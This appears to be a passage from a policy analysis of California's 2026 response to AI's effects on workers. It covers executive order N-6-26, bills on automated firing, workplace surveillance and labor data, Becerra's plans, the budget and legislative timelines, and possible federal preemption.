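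At the CalMatters Ideas Festival in Sacramento, Gonzalez argued that the order fell short because it did not set stronger limits on how AI can affect workers, according to HSJ Chronicle's *Can CA help its workers survive the AI disruption?* She also thought society could decide to keep people in some jobs, such as teaching and health care, whatever AI can do. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic was more optimistic. The state's tax department gets more than 800,000 calls a year, and he said Claude had shortened calls and response times, "enabling the same employees to do more". But if calls take less time, the department may also replace fewer of the people who leave.

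SEIU Local 1000, a union of state employees, wanted "a real seat at the table" when agencies introduce AI. Its president, Anica Walls, said workers were already complaining about tools that made mistakes and created extra work. The union told members in its *Statement on new AI executive order* (2026) that the order requires agencies to prepare support "like improved severance packages", but the order requires only a review of severance practices.

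Legislators said much less about the order itself. Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo argued for gathering evidence first. While promoting AB 2545, her bill on gaps in labor-market data, she said the state must have "accurate, comprehensive data" to protect workers. *AB 2545* (2026), a California Assembly bill analysis, also said that lawmakers lacked critical information. It cited a survey in which most economists expected growth to stay fairly close to historical patterns, but thought that very rapid progress in AI could eliminate millions of jobs. A state that planned for one of these futures could be badly prepared for the other. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, raised a different problem with acting early, telling Wang that new AI laws seem outdated within two months.

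How much evidence the state needs depends on the policy. Before spending billions on a new benefit, legislators should have a rough idea of how many people AI will displace. But that number has little bearing on whether an employer may fire someone because of a software score. EDD's data could not have settled that question, so legislators lost little by deciding it in 2026 without waiting for the data.

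### Automated firing and workplace surveillance

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying only on AI or other automated systems to fire or discipline someone. The Senate passed it two days before Newsom signed N-6-26. The Assembly passed it on 30 August, according to the California Farm Bureau. Once the law takes effect on 1 July 2027, if a delivery company's software recommends firing a driver for late deliveries, a person will have to review the case. The reviewer might find that a closed road caused the delays. The review will add little protection if a manager approves 200 recommendations in an afternoon, and the law doesn't stop the company from replacing drivers with self-driving vans.

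Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in 2025. He thought it was too broad and duplicated existing rules, and he worried that it would harm businesses, according to Fisher Phillips' *Employer guide to California's new workplace laws coming in 2026*. SB 7 also covered scheduling, which his office's summary of SB 947 doesn't mention. The narrower scope may have made SB 947 easier to sign, and politics may have too, since union leaders had named the SB 7 veto as one reason they might not support him for president.

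AB 1331, by Assemblymember Sade Elhawary, lost most of its reach before it became law. The 2025 version would have banned monitoring in break rooms, lounges and cafeterias. Fisher Phillips objected in *The 3 biggest concerns for California employers about sweeping employee surveillance bill* (2025) that the ban could weaken efforts to keep workers safe and prevent harassment. That version would also have let workers leave tracking devices behind when off duty, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*.

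By August 2026 the bill covered only bathrooms, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Labor Code section 435 already banned most audio and video recording of employees in restrooms, so the bill's practical benefit is probably protection from other devices. For example, a warehouse worker who wears a location tracker could leave it outside.

AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, bans workplace tools that use AI to infer a worker's emotions or that collect neural data, such as measurements of brain activity. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries fines of up to $500, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance*. The California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) shows that the May version would also have banned tools that draw conclusions from how people walk, or that infer whether they are engaging in legally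 protected activity, such as organizing a union.

The Senate passed AB 1883 by 29 votes to 9, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026). The Farm Bureau said the bill would severely restrain productivity monitoring. That seems overstated for the final version, because software that only counts the boxes a worker packs doesn't infer emotions.

Some tools will be harder to classify. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. She has struggled with software that scores her empathy because her voice is hoarse. AB 1883 might help her, but an employer could argue that the software rates how she sounds to patients, not how she feels.

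Newsom attached signing messages to AB 1331 and AB 1883. His office's announcement links to both messages but doesn't summarize them. Micheli (2025) explains in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* that governors use these messages to tell an agency how to carry out a law or to ask legislators for a follow-up bill, and that the messages aren't binding. Becerra could therefore ignore any request Newsom made in them.

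### A bill to find the missing data

AB 2545 would have required EDD and a 13-member panel to examine what federal, state and local agencies know and don't know about AI's effect on work. The panel would have included three union experts, two experts from AI developers, and representatives of a large employer and a smaller one. By 1 January 2028, it would have had to recommend ways to support affected workers and keep entry routes into skilled jobs open.

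AB 2545 would have required the panel to send its report to the Legislature and post it online. N-6-26 required neither for the August research review, which covers some of the same topics. So even if the agencies finished the review on time, the bill could have given the public access to findings that the order did not.

By the time the bill reached the Assembly floor, three committees had approved it without any votes against, and no group had registered opposition. Cost was a bigger obstacle, because EDD expected to spend about $700,000 on surveys of affected workers, plus an unknown but significant amount on staff and meetings.

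It is unclear whether AB 2545 passed, as no record of its outcome had been found by 6 December. If the Legislature didn't pass it by 31 August, it died with the session, and Schiavo or another member would have to reintroduce it. SB 951 still requires EDD to report on AI and hiring by the same January 2028 date, but that covers only part of what AB 2545 proposed.

### What labor won and lost

Unions won seven of the nine AI bills on their priority list, according to Johnson's updated article. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. Gonzalez was much warmer toward Newsom than in May, saying he was "starting to lead on this issue", but she said unions still had work to do, especially on AI in health care.

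The count of seven makes labor's success look larger than it was. Legislators had removed provisions on longer notice and hiring-freeze reports from SB 951, on break rooms from AB 1331, and on gait and protected activity from AB 1883. The final laws give workers more information and some protection from unfair treatment, but none makes an employer pay more when it replaces people with AI. Severance would, which may be why employers' lawyers have watched that part of the order most closely.

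### What Becerra has said about AI and jobs

In his campaign platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, Becerra promises to continuously track AI's effects on wages, employment and displacement in each industry, whereas EDD's dashboard covers only unemployment claims. He wants the findings to guide spending on training and, if necessary, broader policy changes. He also promises transition support for workers, human review of important automated decisions, and full funding for CalCompute. State employees would get a say before an agency automates part of their work, which is close to what SEIU Local 1000 requested.

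The platform gives no amounts or deadlines. It says that the government must be ready to adjust taxes and spending and do "whatever it takes to keep people employed", but doesn't explain what would trigger these measures. Becerra has also raised the idea of the public owning shares in AI companies. He told an audience that "we could buy some equity in AI", then declined to endorse the policy when reporters asked about it, according to a CalMatters profile (2026).

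As a new congressman in 1993, Becerra voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement because he believed that added labor protections and a lending program would shield American workers. He told CalMatters that jobs disappeared anyway, and that he learned not to support a policy until he fully understood it. That experience might lead him to want to see the Labor Agency's evidence before backing severance or a larger training program. He might also doubt that transition support is enough without stronger protections.

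Miller and Kuang (2026) report in *‘Becerra era’* that Becerra has promised to work closely with the Legislature, whereas Newsom tended to get involved at the last minute. Legislators may therefore learn Becerra's views earlier than they learned Newsom's.

### What each kind of proposal would need

Becerra can keep, change or cancel N-6-26 after he takes office. He could use it to publish the Labor Agency's work or set new deadlines, but most of the larger proposals need the Legislature's approval. The table shows the usual route for each kind of proposal.

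| Proposal | Who could adopt it | Earliest likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the November submissions | Governor | Immediately |
| Promote Work Sharing, or offer an optional online form for layoff notices | EDD | Early 2027 |
| Let companies use Work Sharing when automation reduces their need for staff | EDD by regulation, if the statute leaves room | Late 2027 |
| Fund more subsidized or service jobs | Legislature, in the budget | July 2027 |
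| Lower Cal-WARN's threshold, lengthen notice or require severance | Legislature, by an ordinary bill | January 2028 |
| Charge AI companies a levy | Legislature, by a two-thirds vote if the levy is a tax | Second half of 2027 |

A regulation can fill in the details of a statute but can't contradict it. EDD couldn't lower Cal-WARN's threshold from 50 layoffs to 25, for example, because the Legislature set the threshold in the statute. To adopt a regulation, EDD would have to publish the proposed text, accept comments for at least 45 days, respond to them, and send the regulation to the Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether the agency had the authority to adopt it. EDD couldn't avoid this process by calling a binding rule "guidance". If it published a proposed Work Sharing rule in April 2027, finishing by autumn would be fast, so regulation might be only a few months faster than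 passing a new law.

### The budget

Becerra takes office on 4 January 2027, and the state constitution requires him to propose a budget by 10 January, which leaves little time to design a new jobs program. Departments normally send their spending requests to the Department of Finance in late summer, so even recommendations delivered on 17 November came late for the January budget. The revised budget in mid-May is a more realistic chance to fund a new program. Legislators must pass the budget by 15 June, and the new fiscal year starts on 1 July.

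The state budget will probably be tight. The Assembly's analysis of AB 2545 cites the Legislative Analyst's Office's warning of deficits of around $35 billion a year from 2027–28. Six-month subsidized jobs for 1,000 people would cost $15.6 million, which would barely affect the deficit, but legislators would be adding a program while cutting others. Severance and longer notice cost the state very little because employers pay for them, so a deficit could make legislators more interested in them, although employers would still object.

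A sharp fall in AI share prices could make this worse. Walters (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that California's budget relies on the proceeds of AI stock, so technology companies might lay off workers just as the state loses the revenue to help them.

### How long a severance law would take

Suppose a state senator introduces a bill in February 2027 requiring one week's severance for each year of service. Most bills must wait 30 days before a committee can act, so the first hearing would be in March or April. The Senate Appropriations Committee would consider the cost in May, and the full Senate would normally have to pass the bill by early June. The Assembly would then have until about mid-September to pass it, and Becerra until about mid-October to sign or veto it. If he signed it, the law would take effect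 on 1 January 2028, nearly nine months too late for the 60 workers in the earlier example, whose company plans to lay them off on 5 April 2027.

The Legislature has two ways to move faster. With a two-thirds vote in each house, it can pass an urgency measure, which takes effect as soon as the Governor signs it. It can also put policy changes into the bills that accompany the budget, which need only a simple majority and take effect immediately. A change to Cal-WARN could become law that way in the summer of 2027, but legislators and the public would have less time to examine it. A bill that stalls in 2027 can often continue in 2028, the second year of the session.

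### The new session's first AI bills

News searches covering 1 November to 6 December found no reaction from legislators to the Labor Agency's submissions and no bill announced in response. That may change quickly, since members could not formally introduce bills for the 2027–28 session until 7 December.

The AI bills legislators have announced concern safety. Senator Josh Becker has proposed controls on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on his November safety report. He planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing to carry out the bills before they passed.

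Newsom would like the Legislature to pass the safety bills in a special session. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, also asked for one in a statement that Newsom collected from supporters. Wolffe thinks Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call it. Under the state constitution, legislators in a special session can pass laws only on the subjects that the governor lists when calling it. If Becerra listed only AI safety, they couldn't add severance or layoff notice.

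Becerra could include jobs, but he would have a weaker case for urgency than with the safety bills, which follow a published report with specific recommendations. Legislators have no public text from the Labor Agency to turn into a bill, though they could write one without the agency's help, as Reyes did with SB 951. Publishing the submissions in January would still give them several weeks to use the agency's research before the usual late-February deadline for new bills.

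### Could the federal government override these rules?

Attempts in Washington to block state AI laws have mostly failed so far. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules. Akin Gump had counted only one such court challenge by June 2026. At the end of September, Newsom was still criticizing Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules, ABC News reported, while Trump was promoting a voluntary agreement for technology leaders to police themselves.

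Trump's order doesn't cancel any state law by itself. Once SB 951 and SB 947 take effect, California employers must follow them unless Congress, or a federal agency using powers Congress gave it, overrides them or a court blocks them. The effect of a new federal law on layoff rules would depend on its wording.

The House's 2025 moratorium covered laws regulating AI and automated decision systems, but it made an exception for general laws that treat AI like other technology. Under a moratorium with similar wording, California could probably still require 90 days' notice of every mass layoff, or severance for everyone whose job an employer eliminates, because neither rule would depend on whether the employer used AI.

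SB 947 would be much more vulnerable because it directly restricts how employers use automated decisions. SB 951 is harder to judge. Its disclosures cover conventional robots as well as AI, and they regulate what an employer writes in a layoff notice, not how an AI system works. But a company could still argue that requiring it to describe the technology singles out automation.

Employers might also object on free-speech grounds. Trump's order specifically targets state laws that unconstitutionally force companies developing or using AI to disclose information. Courts generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as how many people they are laying off. But an employer could argue that whether AI was a "substantial" cause is a matter of opinion. A clearer definition of "substantial" would help California answer that objection.

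California can require notice of smaller layoffs or longer notice because the federal WARN Act preserves workers' rights under other laws. Severance requirements would still have to avoid conflicting with the federal law on employee benefit plans. The Labor Agency's recommendations would be more likely to survive a federal ban on state AI laws if they set the same notice and severance for every mass layoff than if they applied only to AI.
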